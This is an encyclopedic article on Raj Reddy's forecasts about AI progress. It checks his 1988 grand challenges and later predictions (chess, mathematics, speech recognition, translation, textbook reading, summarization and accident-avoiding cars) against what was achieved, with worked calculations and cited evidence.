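# Raj Reddy's forecasts about AI progress and their track record

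## Who Reddy is, and his forecasts on chess and mathematics

Raj Reddy (born 1937) is an Indian-American computer scientist and a pioneer of speech recognition. From the 1980s to the 2020s he publicly predicted what artificial intelligence (AI) would be able to do, sometimes naming a date. He grew up in a village near Madras that had no electricity and trained as a civil engineer. In *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Raj Reddy* (Markoff, 2018), he says he first used a computer in Australia in 1959. He earned his doctorate at Stanford under John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and moved to Carnegie Mellon University in 1969. The university lists him as founding director of its Robotics Institute (1979–1991) and dean of its School of Computer Science (1991–1999). In 1994 he shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Edward Feigenbaum.

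He was also president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence from 1987 to 1989, and his presidential address of 1988 contains his best-known forecasts. Funders of research were asking at the time what AI had achieved and what it would do next. They had some leverage: DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency and the field's main patron, had cut off its program in speech and image understanding earlier in the decade. Reddy (1988), in *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, answered with an account of thirty years of findings and a set of "grand challenges", his term for hard research goals whose success or failure non-experts can judge. There were six:

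- a chess machine that beats the world champion
- a computer that discovers a major mathematical result
- a telephone that translates between speakers of different languages
- a car that avoids accidents
- self-organizing systems, which learn by reading and watching
- self-replicating systems, such as a factory in space that makes nearly all its own parts

A goal of this kind becomes a forecast only when it has a date, because without one it can't be proved wrong. Reddy gave a date for chess, predicting that a computer would beat the world champion by about 1998. Most of his challenges have no date, so we can check only whether each was achieved, how long it took, and whether the result passed the test he first set.

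Reddy (2019) returned to the list in *Grand Challenges of AI*, a lecture at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum. He declared the chess and car goals met, along with a version of the textbook-reading goal, and set new challenges. Ganesh Mani, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon, assessed all six original goals in *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges*, an article in AI Magazine (Mani, 2021). He judged chess completed, the translating telephone mostly done, and the car more than halfway there. He found moderate progress on self-organizing systems, a "modicum" on self-replicating ones, and only minor discoveries in mathematics. He suggested that researchers had concentrated on narrow, well-defined tasks, where progress is easier than on tasks that need common sense.

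Mani also wrote that the challenges were for "the subsequent thirty years", but Reddy's published address sets no such period. Mani thanks Reddy for early conversations and guidance, so the figure may come from Reddy's recollection. However, it first appeared after the thirty years had passed, so the 1988 challenges can't be treated as dated forecasts.

### Chess

The computer scientist Edward Fredkin put up a $100,000 prize for the chess goal at Reddy's suggestion, Reddy told Markoff. Carnegie Mellon held the money for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. There were also smaller prizes of $5,000 for the first machine to reach master level and $10,000 for the first to play like a grandmaster. Ken Thompson and Joseph Condon of Bell Laboratories had collected the $5,000 by January 1984 for their machine Belle.

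For the date, Reddy relied on a trend that his colleague Hans Berliner had measured. Berliner, himself a builder of chess machines, found that the best programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year. Chess ratings measure relative strength: a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points out of every eleven against the weaker one. Suppose that the best machine of 1988 stood at 2400, the threshold for a senior master in the United States, and that beating the champion takes about 2800. Then

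(2800 − 2400) ÷ 45 ≈ 8.9 years,

which leads to 1997. Reddy concluded that a champion machine should exist "by about 1998". The two end points here are a reconstruction, though the lower one fits the machines of the day. In September 1988 Berliner's Hitech, then the highest-rated computer in the world, had a rating of 2407 and beat the grandmaster Arnold Denker by 3½ games to ½.

Berliner's rate of 45 points a year can be roughly checked against the ratings of individual machines. Belle became a master in about 1983, and Reddy later put its rating at 2250. The rise from there to Hitech's 2407 works out at about 31 points a year. But another Carnegie Mellon machine, Deep Thought, had reached 2551 by the end of 1988, and measured to that point the rate is about 60. Berliner's figure falls between the two. At 31 points a year, a machine would beat the champion in 2001, and at 60 it would do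 so in 1995. The method therefore supported only an approximate forecast, and Reddy qualified his with "about".

A team of students built Deep Thought. Berliner (1989), in *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize*, reported that in its first season it tied for second place among more than twenty masters in May 1988, then tied for eighteenth at the U.S. Open in August, where hardware and software bugs spoiled its play. Over the Thanksgiving weekend it entered the Software Toolworks Championship in California, where the field included the former world champion Mikhail Tal. Hsu (1988), in *Deep Thought claiming Fredkin Intermediate Prize*, reported that it scored 6½ out of 8 and had a performance rating of about 2660 over 25 consecutive games, well above the 2500 required for the $10,000 prize. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of the builders, posted that message on December 17, 1988, two days after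 the official publication date of Reddy's address. Time magazine reported that the machine beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen and tied for first with Tony Miles. The Chessprogramming wiki gives its performance rating for that tournament alone as 2745.

A performance rating is based on a particular run of games, and a short run can overstate a player's strength. Even so, Deep Thought was well ahead of the 2400 in the reconstruction above. Projecting Berliner's trend forward from Deep Thought's official rating of 2551 would have predicted a champion machine by the middle of 1994, three years too early.

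Reddy's address contains a second estimate, which started from the amount of computation that good chess seemed to need. A chess program of that period chose its move by building a tree of possible positions from its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on to a fixed depth. It scored every position at that depth on things like material and the safety of the king. Then it worked backwards through the tree, taking the branch with the highest score on its own turns and assuming the opponent would take the one with the lowest.

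The trouble is the size of the tree. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking twelve half-moves ahead (six by each side) means 35¹² positions, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸. Alpha-beta pruning cuts this down by skipping moves that cannot change the choice. Say the program has already found that move A guarantees it a score of +1. It turns to move B and sees that the opponent's first reply leads to −2. It can drop B at once, without looking at the other 34 replies, because the opponent will never let B be worth more than −2. The final choice is exactly what the full search would have produced. With *b* moves per position and a depth of *d* half-moves, a program lucky enough to try the best moves first has to score only

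*b*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1

positions instead of *b*^*d*, where the brackets mean rounding up and rounding down. For 35 moves and twelve half-moves this comes to about 3.7 billion.

Reddy estimated that grandmaster play required searching 3.1 billion positions in three minutes, the average time per move in a tournament, or roughly 16 or 17 million positions a second. Readers can't reproduce the counts in his printed table by simply raising the branching factor (the number of legal moves per position) to a power. But the best-case formula for a pruned search of about twelve half-moves gives a number of the same order of magnitude as 3.1 billion.

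Reddy's estimate was higher than grandmaster play requires. Deep Thought examined about 700,000 positions a second, less than a twentieth of his estimate, and was already beating grandmasters in the year he gave the address. IBM hired the Carnegie Mellon team and built Deep Thought's successor, Deep Blue, a parallel computer with hundreds of chips designed only for chess. Its speed in 1997 is usually given as about 200 million positions a second, some twelve times Reddy's estimate, but Deep Blue had to beat the champion, which is harder than playing at the grandmaster strength he had in mind.

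Deep Blue's success did not depend on speed alone. The reasons Mani lists for it include search extensions, which follow critical lines of play deeper than the rest, and a database of grandmaster games. Reddy's cruder method, extending the trend in ratings, probably did better than his estimate in positions per second because ratings reflect results and so include the effects of these other features.

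In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, by 3½ to 2½ over six games. It was the first match a computer had won against a reigning champion, Peterson (1997) reported in *Silicon Champions of the Game*; the last game lasted barely more than an hour. Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane split the $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*. Deep Blue met the original criterion, defeating the champion, with a year to spare, though a one-point margin over six games doesn't prove that it was the stronger player. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the champion of the day, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2, which removed any doubt that a computer could outplay a world champion.

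Reddy later got the date wrong. In his 2019 slides, he wrote that Deep Blue settled the challenge in 1996, although he labelled a photograph in the same slides "1997 Chess World Champion Team". The lecture's abstract, *Grand Challenges in AI*, repeats 1996 and calls the champion "Boris Kasparov". Deep Blue played Kasparov in February 1996, winning the first game but losing the match 4 to 2. Counting that as success would replace the original criterion with winning a single game. There is no sign that Reddy meant to do this. It looks like a slip, since he had given Markoff the right date a year before the lecture.

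Forecasts about computer chess had a poor record. Herbert Simon, another founder of AI and later Reddy's colleague at Carnegie Mellon, said in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would "be the world's chess champion". He was off by thirty years. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes the line as an example of the field's early overconfidence. Reddy knew the episode well and included himself in the criticism, telling Markoff, "All of us in AI were kind of wildly optimistic with no basis". He blamed the failures on problems that were harder than anyone had understood and computers that were too weak to solve them.

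By 1988, programs had played in human tournaments for two decades and had left a record of ratings on a single scale, so a forecaster could measure the rate of progress and extend it. Reddy said he was doing this, and his ten-year forecast was off by only about a year. That is a good result, though the measurement was Berliner's and the extrapolation takes one line of arithmetic. Reddy also knew better than most people in 1988 what was coming. According to the encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, the machine's development began in 1985 with ChipTest, a project at Carnegie Mellon, so its builders came out of his own department while he was helping to run the prize they were trying to win. His forecast is better evidence for trend extrapolation where a single number captures progress than for any special foresight about AI in general.

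### Mathematical discovery

Unlike chess programs, theorem-proving programs had no ratings, so there was no trend to extrapolate, and Reddy set no date for the second challenge on his list, which was in mathematics. It also had a Fredkin prize, for a major mathematical result found by a computer.

The prize began without a definition of what would count as major. In *Fredkin Prize for Computer Math Discovery*, Amarel (1984) circulated an announcement that quotes Reddy and names the committee that would define the rules. Woody Bledsoe of the University of Texas chaired it, and the members included McCarthy and the mathematicians Paul Halmos and Daniel Gorenstein.

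In the mid-1980s the Fredkin Foundation transferred its three prizes for automatic theorem proving to the American Mathematical Society (AMS). The most ambitious, the Leibniz Prize, appears to be the one in Reddy's challenge. The AMS's *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes* describes it as a prize for "a 'substantial' theorem in which the computer played a major role", good enough to compete for an established AMS prize or even a Fields Medal. The computer's role had to go beyond the "mere auxiliary". It could qualify by contributing, for example, a novel technique, an original definition or an interesting intermediate result. The committee conceded that these criteria were hard to define precisely.

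The wording of the mathematics prize leaves room for dispute in a way that the chess prize did not. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match, by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. The theorem is substantial and the computer's role was indispensable. Most people would call that role auxiliary, because the two mathematicians designed the argument and the machine did the checking, but others could reasonably disagree.

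The Leibniz Prize seems never to have been awarded. The AMS lists recipients only for the two lesser prizes, which honoured foundational work and promising current research. The 1991 recipients include Bledsoe and the pair Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore. The AMS also says that support for the prizes has ended and that it plans no more awards.

Thirty years after the address, the challenge was still open. In the abstract of his 2019 lecture, Reddy put "Discovery of a Major Mathematical Result by AI" first on his unfinished agenda for the century, although the item is missing from the agenda in his slides. Two years later, Mani agreed that the challenge was still open. He described progress in numerical experiments that suggested new facts for people to prove and in programs that proved theorems automatically. He also mentioned Thomas Hales's computer-aided proof of the Kepler conjecture,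 on the densest way to pack spheres. In his view, none of this amounted to a major result that human mathematicians had not known, and he called such a discovery a significant step still to come.

Mani attributes a thirty-year deadline to the challenges, which this one had missed by 2018. Reddy set no deadline in the published address.

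## Speech recognition, translation and answering questions from textbooks

Reddy set dates for progress in speech recognition, his own field, as he did for chess. He had already seen researchers in the field meet a goal on time. In 1971 a group under Allen Newell, his colleague at Carnegie Mellon, proposed building a machine within five years that understood connected speech, meaning speech without pauses between the words. The machine was to handle many speakers and a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and to misunderstand fewer than 10% of requests. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy reported that his group's program Harpy met this goal in September 1976, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words and 5% of requests misunderstood. He called it a rare case in AI of "a five year prediction that was in fact realized on time".

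Harpy's test conditions were easy, though. Five people asked for documents through close-talking microphones, in sentences that followed a fixed grammar. On strings of spoken digits, Harpy got 2% of words wrong when tuned to the speaker, 7% across twenty speakers without tuning, and up to 11% over the telephone.

In his 1976 review of the field, Reddy forecast that it would be possible to build a connected-speech system for $20,000 within ten years. In 2014, Reddy, Xuedong Huang and James Baker conceded in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* that this took longer than projected, although the systems that eventually arrived cost much less. They didn't say how much longer, and their restatement of the forecast gives no vocabulary size or error rate, so the length of the delay depends on what one counts. If the test is general dictation on a personal computer, the delay was about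 eleven years.

The 1988 forecasts started from Sphinx, a system that his student Kai-Fu Lee had built. It recognized connected speech from any speaker, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and 94% word accuracy. A recognizer of this type measures the sound about a hundred times a second, recording how much energy it has at different frequencies. It then searches for the sequence of words *W* that best accounts for the measurements *X*, which means making

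P(*X* | *W*) × P(*W*)

as large as possible. P(*X* | *W*) is the probability of those sounds if someone said those words, and the system estimates it from recordings of many speakers. P(*W*) is the probability that anyone would say those words at all, which comes from a grammar or from statistics on text. There are far too many possible sentences to try each one, so Harpy had introduced "beam search", which keeps only the most promising partial sentences at each step and drops the rest.

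P(*W*) helped Sphinx a lot, because the system's grammar listed which words could follow each word and left about 60 to choose from at each point. A recognizer for ordinary dictation has to allow almost any sequence of words.

In the 1988 address, Reddy predicted that within a decade researchers would have satisfactory solutions to speech recognition's problems of cost, real-time response, speaker independence, noise and spontaneous speech. He also predicted that before 2000 there would be machines that took dictation in continuous speech with a large vocabulary.

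The dictation forecast came true in 1997, the year the Computer History Museum gives for Dragon NaturallySpeaking, the first product of its kind. James and Janet Baker, who founded Dragon Systems, had moved to Carnegie Mellon in 1972 with Reddy's encouragement, so he again had ties to the people who fulfilled his forecast. IBM released a rival the same summer. Gross, Judge and colleagues (1998) put the accuracy of IBM's programs at more than 95% in the Business Week article *Let's Talk!*. That is close to Sphinx's accuracy, but the new products had vocabularies of tens of thousands of words and accepted nearly any sentence. At 95%, a user still had to correct about fifteen words on a 300-word page.

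The five problems in the other forecast fared differently:

- **Cost and real-time response.** Researchers solved both. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, a survey from the mid-1990s, describes accurate large-vocabulary recognition in real time on ordinary workstations, without special hardware. By 1997 a home computer was enough.
- **Speaker independence.** This was half solved. The same survey describes laboratory systems that worked for any speaker, but dictation products did not work well straight out of the box. Each user had to train them for at least several minutes to get acceptable accuracy, according to Speech Technology's *Despite Great Progress, Engine and Interface Challenges Remain*.
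- **Spontaneous speech.** Reddy was wrong about this. On Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers, the best recognizers of 1997 got about 43% of words wrong, against about 4% for people.
- **Noise.** He was wrong here too, and by his own account. Sixteen years after the deadline, Reddy, Huang and Baker wrote that recognizers "still degrade catastrophically" under small changes that a human listener hardly notices.

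The usual measure in such comparisons is the word error rate. To calculate it, one lines up the machine's transcript with a correct one and counts the substituted words (*S*), the deleted words (*D*) and the inserted words (*I*). With *N* words in the correct transcript,

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ *N*.

Microsoft got the error rate on Switchboard down to 5.9% in 2016, matching the professional transcribers it had hired, so spontaneous speech over a clear line took nearly two decades longer than Reddy expected. Recognizers still make more errors in harder conditions. In the summer of 2025 one of the best open models, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, had an error rate of about 1.6% on clearly read audiobooks, but about 10% on recorded meetings and on company earnings calls with speakers from many countries. Accents and dialects also affect accuracy. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues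 at Stanford tested five commercial recognizers on interviews with Americans and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Whether today's systems are a "satisfactory" solution depends on the use. They are good enough for captions and voice messages, but a 10% error rate would be a problem in a medical record.

The 2014 article also made a new forecast that within forty years, by 2054, speech recognition would "pass the Turing test", which Reddy and his coauthors explained as matching and then exceeding human ability in everyday situations. The Switchboard result came two years after the article, which suggests that forty years was cautious, although telephone conversations are only a small part of everyday listening. The coauthors listed several obstacles, including a lack of what they called Socrates' wisdom, the ability to recognize that one doesn't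 know a word. This problem has persisted. Koenecke and others reported in 2024 that Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recognizer, invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested.

### The translating telephone

In 1988 Reddy said a translating telephone would need three parts. A speech recognizer would have to handle a very large vocabulary and unrehearsed speech. A translation program would have to deal with the recognizer's output, including ambiguous, ungrammatical and unfinished sentences. A synthetic voice would then speak the translation, keeping the character of the original speaker's voice. He gave no date for such a telephone.

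All three parts worked together on stage in 2012, when Rick Rashid, Microsoft's head of research, spoke English and a computer repeated it in Chinese. Opus Research's *Microsoft's Head of Research Showcases Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2012) explains that the system compared a sample of Rashid's speech with a database of Chinese speakers and built its voice from those closest in pitch, timbre and rhythm. The recognizer still got about 15% of words wrong. Rashid thought the technology would break down language barriers "within a few years".

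In 2021 Mani judged the challenge "mostly done", based on phone apps such as Google Translate and on Google Assistant's interpreter mode, which covered 44 languages. He noted that they struggled with metaphors, slang and technical material such as a doctor's spoken notes. He did not discuss the voice, and those apps spoke in a stock voice, so they did not meet one of the three parts of the original criterion. Voice imitation spread soon afterwards. LMU's *Polyglot machines* (2024) describes a tool from September 2023 that was supposed to translate a person's speech in a video into almost any language, in the person's own voice and with matching lip movements. Translating a video is easier than translating a call because the software does not have to work in real time.

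Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in August 2025, comes close to what Reddy literally described. It translates phone calls live between English and about ten other languages, in a voice modelled on each caller's. Reddy never specified how accurate the translating telephone had to be, so it is fair to call the challenge met for those languages, 37 years after he set it.

His later goal was much wider, and he seems to have been undecided about how much remained to be done. In *AI* (Reddy 2018), slides for a July 2018 conference talk, he listed "Any Language to Any Language" translation among recent breakthroughs and credited it to Google Translate. In the same talk he complained that companies offered speech translation only in commercially attractive languages, which left out many of the semi-literate people who needed it most. Fourteen months later, in the Heidelberg lecture, he listed text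 translation and speech translation between any two of the top 100 languages as unfinished goals, each with "less than 5% error".

He didn't say 5% of what. Speech recognition output can be compared with a correct transcript, but a sentence has many good translations. Suppose the reference translation is "The meeting starts at nine" and the machine writes "The meeting begins at nine". Its word error rate is 20%, though a reader would find nothing to correct. Leaving "not" out of a twenty-word sentence gives an error rate of only 5% but reverses the meaning.

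It also matters whether one counts words or sentences. If a system gets each word wrong with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, the chance that a twenty-word sentence contains no error is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so nearly two sentences in three have a mistake. To get 95% of such sentences entirely right, the system would have to keep its error rate per word below about 0.26%, a standard roughly twenty times as strict. Reddy knew this problem from his own work. In the 1970s his group's Hearsay-II, a sister program of Harpy, got 42% of sentences wrong on one test, but misunderstood only 26%.

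A hundred languages make 100 × 99 = 9,900 directions of translation, so an average error rate below 5% could hide terrible results between, say, Amharic and Khmer. Many systems translate between two small languages by going through English, and two steps with 5% error each can produce nearly 10% in total. In speech translation, recognition errors add to translation errors in the same way.

Translation systems quickly came to cover the languages. In 2020 Facebook released M2M-100, which Mani reported could translate between any pair of 100 languages without relying on English data. Meta's SeamlessM4T of 2023 understood speech in about 100 languages but could speak only about 35. In December 2025 Google began offering live translation through headphones in more than 70. Translation quality is harder to establish, but the organizers of the main annual machine translation contest concluded in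 2024, after language models had won most of the language pairs, that the problem was not yet solved.

People in the translation business still describe multilingual conversation as something to come. Euronews' *VivaTech 2026* (2026) reports that Jarek Kutylowski, head of the translation company DeepL, sees meetings in which everyone speaks and hears their own language as "within reach". He has a product to sell, so he is more likely to overstate the progress than to understate it. Reddy was no more specific in 2024, when, as Kalinić reports in *Smartwatches for pandemic control and AI at the service of humanity*, he said that AI will "eventually" let anyone watch any film, read any textbook and talk to anyone, whatever the language. There seems to be no published test of speech translation in all 9,900 directions between 100 languages, and without one nobody can say that the 100-language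 goal has been reached, under any reading of "5% error".

### Answering the questions at the end of the chapter

Reddy's challenge on self-organizing systems included a test in which a machine would read a chapter of a college freshman text and answer the questions at the end. The difficulty was getting knowledge out of ordinary prose. Mani noted that some early attempts avoided this problem by having people translate both the textbook and the questions into a formal language by hand.

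In his 2019 lecture, Reddy said that Aristo, a system from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had "successfully demonstrated" understanding of science textbooks. The test was the New York Regents science exam for eighth grade. Aristo contained several programs, called solvers, that each scored the possible answers. Reddy described its progress in three stages.

The first set of solvers looked things up. Take one of his examples, a question on what may cause infections, with the options mutations, microorganisms, toxic substances and climate changes. One solver searched a large body of text for a sentence that stated an answer outright, and found "Products contaminated with microorganisms may cause infection." Another measured how strongly the words of the question and each answer go together, using pointwise mutual information:

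PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ P(*a*, *b*) ÷ (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

P(*a*, *b*) is how often the two terms occur near each other, and P(*a*) × P(*b*) is how often they would do so by chance. "Infection" and "microorganism" occur together far more often than chance would predict, so that answer gets a high score. A third solver looked for links between question and answer through a list of 5,000 scientific terms. These methods were enough to score 58.1%, though none of them requires understanding what an infection is.

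The second stage added some reasoning and brought the score to 72.2%. One solver pulled simple facts out of text and connected them into a graph that supported an answer. Another judged how strongly each retrieved sentence implied the answer, and a third applied rules about how an increase in one quantity affects another. In the third stage the institute added large language models, which represent a word according to its context and so can tell a river bank from Deutsche Bank. The score rose to 90.7%, or about 108 of the 119 questions. Because the models were added last, the gain of 18.5 points doesn't show how well they would have done alone.

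This was an impressive result, but it was a substituted criterion, an easier test than the one Reddy had set:

- The questions were for thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds, not college students.
- All were multiple choice. With four options, guessing gets about 25%, and a college textbook often asks for a worked solution.
- The test left out questions with diagrams.
- Nobody gave Aristo a chapter to study. It drew on a large collection of text and on language models that had learned from much more.

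Language models approached the original criterion a few years later. In June 2022, Google's Minerva solved nearly a third of a set of more than 200 undergraduate problems, mostly in the sciences. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 4 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exams in chemistry and physics, and 5 in biology. American high-school students take these exams, which include written answers, for college credit. SciBench, a test published the same year, was very nearly what Reddy had asked for. It consisted of several hundred problems from college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics, and GPT-4 solved fewer than half of them.

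Later models did much better. MMMU is a large set of questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, nearly all of which require looking at a picture or diagram. It is a fair measure of what Aristo's test omitted, although most of it is multiple choice. GPT-4 scored 56% on it in late 2023, and GPT-5 scored 84% in August 2025, slightly above the median of the human experts who had taken it. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing full proofs for problems that most freshmen could not solve. The original criterion was therefore met sometime between 2023 and 2025, four to six years after Reddy said it had been.

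One could object that these models had studied thousands of textbooks in training, whereas Reddy wanted a machine to learn from the chapter in front of it. The best evidence comes from Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In early 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a Kalamang grammar book, a word list and some example sentences. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. Later that year, Seth Aycock and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam found that almost all the benefit in such tests came from the grammar book's translated examples, and hardly any from its explanations of grammar. So the models could pick up new material from a text, but it is less clear that they were learning from explanations as a student does.

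### Summaries and the encyclopedia on demand

Reddy also expected machines to condense what people had no time to read or watch. In *Toward Teleportation, Time Travel and Immortality* (Reddy, 2001), a talk he gave in March 1997, he predicted that "predictable advances" in summarization would let people see *Gone With the Wind*, which lasts nearly four hours, in an hour or less and the Super Bowl in under half an hour, without missing any of the fun. He named no year for this, though the talk as a whole covered the next fifty years. In 2019 he still listed summaries of books, talks, music and films as unfinished work.

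Language models can now summarize books in seconds, though not always faithfully. In 2024, Yekyung Kim and colleagues had readers check AI summaries of 26 recent novels and other books, and the best model, Claude 3 Opus, got about nine in ten claims right. Automatic sports highlights have worked well for longer, because crowd noise and the score show which moments matter. IBM's software was picking out tennis highlights at Wimbledon by 2017. Drama is harder to shorten, since a cut has to preserve the plot. Amazon began testing AI-made video recaps of television series in November 2025 and withdrew them the next month, after the recap of *Fallout* got parts of the story wrong. Those recaps lasted only a few minutes, and making them is a much more modest task than cutting *Gone With the Wind* to an hour while keeping it fun to watch.

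Reddy had already proposed the "encyclopedia on demand" as an open problem in AI in 2003. The name suggests an article on any subject, written on request. Since early 2025, several companies have sold something very similar, "deep research" tools that search the web for some minutes and then write a long report with references. Reddy set no standard of accuracy for the goal, but an encyclopedia is of limited use if readers can't trust it. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test in which journalists from 18 countries checked how four popular AI assistants answered questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources.

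## Driverless cars and machines that build things

In 1988 Reddy described an accident-avoiding car with an "intelligent cruise control" that would use sonar, laser and vision to detect and respond to danger. He thought it could eliminate 80% to 90% of fatal accidents and add less than 10% to the cost of the car. He gave no date. The car was not driverless, and a system that only helped an ordinary driver would meet the goal if it prevented enough deaths.

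The two percentages make this goal easier to check than most of Reddy's others, but the 80% to 90% could refer either to cars that carry the system or to all cars on the road. Mani took it to mean all cars and compared the goal with the national death rate. Counting only cars with the system is fairer to Reddy as a forecaster of technology, since no device can prevent accidents in cars that don't have it.

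### From cruise control to a desert race

In his 1997 talk, Reddy said that the accident-avoiding car would be the first invention to have "a major impact on society". He put the annual toll of American car accidents at about 40,000 deaths and $55 billion in repairs. He argued that eliminating even half of these accidents would save enough to pay for fifty years of basic research in information technology. He used the figure of one half to illustrate how much was at stake, so it doesn't count as a forecast.

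His colleague Charles Thorpe then presented Navlab, a series of self-driving vehicles that Carnegie Mellon had been building since the mid-1980s with DARPA funding. One of its programs, ALVINN, was a neural network that took a low-resolution camera image of the road and produced a steering direction. It learned to steer by adjusting its connections until its output matched what a human driver was doing. A later vehicle, Navlab 5, steered itself more than 98% of the way from Washington, D.C., to San Diego.

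People steered for the remaining fifty miles or so. The two researchers on board also worked the accelerator and brake for the whole trip, and braking is a large part of avoiding an accident. Thorpe mentioned another use of the same vision system that was closer to the 1988 goal. It monitored the road while a person drove, and sounded an alarm if the driver fell asleep and the vehicle began to drift off the road.

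By 2019 the goal had changed. In his Heidelberg slides, Reddy called it the "Accident Avoiding Car (Driverless Car) Challenge" and wrote that it was "decided" in 2005, when five vehicles finished a DARPA race in the Mojave Desert. He wrote that the race was meant to show that autonomous vehicles could cover long distances over difficult terrain at speeds useful to the military. No vehicle had finished the first race, in 2004. The 2005 course was 132 miles long, and Stanford's car, Stanley, won the $2 million prize, ahead of two Carnegie Mellon vehicles.

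DARPA gave each team the route as a list of coordinates two hours before the start. Each vehicle had to follow it with nobody aboard and avoid ditches, rocks and fence posts. Stanley took just under seven hours, an average of about 19 miles an hour. The fifth finisher took more than twelve hours, which was over the time limit.

This was a great achievement in robotics, but it was a different test from the one set in 1988, like Aristo's exam in the same lecture. The course had no ordinary traffic, pedestrians or intersections, and the organizers paused vehicles that came too close to one another. Nobody measured how many accidents the technology would prevent, or compared its cost with the price of a car. DARPA's Urban Challenge of 2007 would have been a better choice. The vehicles had to cover sixty miles of streets, merge into traffic and obey traffic rules, and Carnegie Mellon's own entry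 won. Even there, two robots collided at low speed.

### Crashes prevented per car

Automatic emergency braking is the closest thing to Reddy's intelligent cruise control. It tracks whatever is ahead with a camera, radar or both, and brakes if a collision is close and the driver has not reacted.

The best evidence on how well automatic braking works comes from a partnership between automakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA pays for the work, and MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, does the analysis. The main difficulty is that police reports don't record how far each car has driven. The researchers instead use crashes in which a car is hit from behind as a stand-in for the amount of driving, because the car's own braking system has little effect on them. Suppose that, for every 100 times they are hit from behind, cars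 without automatic braking run into the car in front 100 times and cars with it do so 51 times. Automatic braking would then reduce these front-end crashes by 49%.

That is the partnership's estimate for front-to-rear crashes, according to NHTSA's *PARTS*. The reduction was 55% for those that caused at least moderate injury. A separate analysis based on actual mileage found a 50% reduction, which suggests that the stand-in for mileage works. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) describes a dataset of 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes rose from 46% for cars of model years 2015–2017 to 52% for those of 2021–2023.

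However, front-to-rear crashes are only about a quarter of all crashes and well under a tenth of fatal ones. Systems that also brake for pedestrians have had much less effect so far. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* found that they reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside cars by only 9%. NHTSA requires both kinds of braking on new American cars and light trucks by September 2029, and projects that the rule will save at least 360 lives a year, less than 1% of the 39,254 people who died on American roads in 2024. The figure is low partly because most new cars already have some form of the system, but automatic braking would not get near 80% in any case.

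Driverless taxis do much better. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, regularly publishes data comparing its cars with human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no driver, and it reported 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers, and 82% fewer causing any injury.

The company takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and counts them regardless of fault. For the human rate, it uses police reports from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Its 95% reduction is based on three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. That count is so small that a fleet with a true average of nearly nine could record only three by luck. Even at that average, the reduction would be about 85%, which is inside Reddy's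 range.

There are several reasons for caution. Waymo chose the method and has an interest in the result, although it releases the underlying data for others to check. Its cars have driven in no appreciable snow in the cities it compares. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is an easier standard to beat than a sober person in a new car. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses the last problem. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of model years 2018–2021.

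Reddy's goal was about deaths, and on deaths alone Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a conclusion. Americans as a whole suffered about 1.10 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2025. At that rate 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths, and chance alone would turn an expected three into zero about one time in twenty (*e*⁻³ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that the cars prevent at least 80% of deaths, a fleet with no deaths at all would have to drive until 15 were expected:

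15 ÷ 1.10 × 100 million ≈ 1.4 billion miles,

or about five times what Waymo had driven. If deaths fall in line with serious injuries, its cars already meet Reddy's figure on city streets.

### Cost, and deaths across the country

Automatic braking easily passes Reddy's cost test. By the early 2020s it was standard on the Nissan Versa, one of the cheapest new cars in the United States at under $20,000. Nissan could hardly have included it at that price if it cost anything like $2,000.

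Waymo's cars almost certainly cost too much to pass the test. The company doesn't publish the cost of its sensors and computers, but outside estimates have run to tens of thousands of dollars per car. It also pays for depots and for staff who remotely advise the cars in ambiguous situations. Waymo's technology seems to be effective enough and the other is cheap enough, but Reddy expected a single device to be both.

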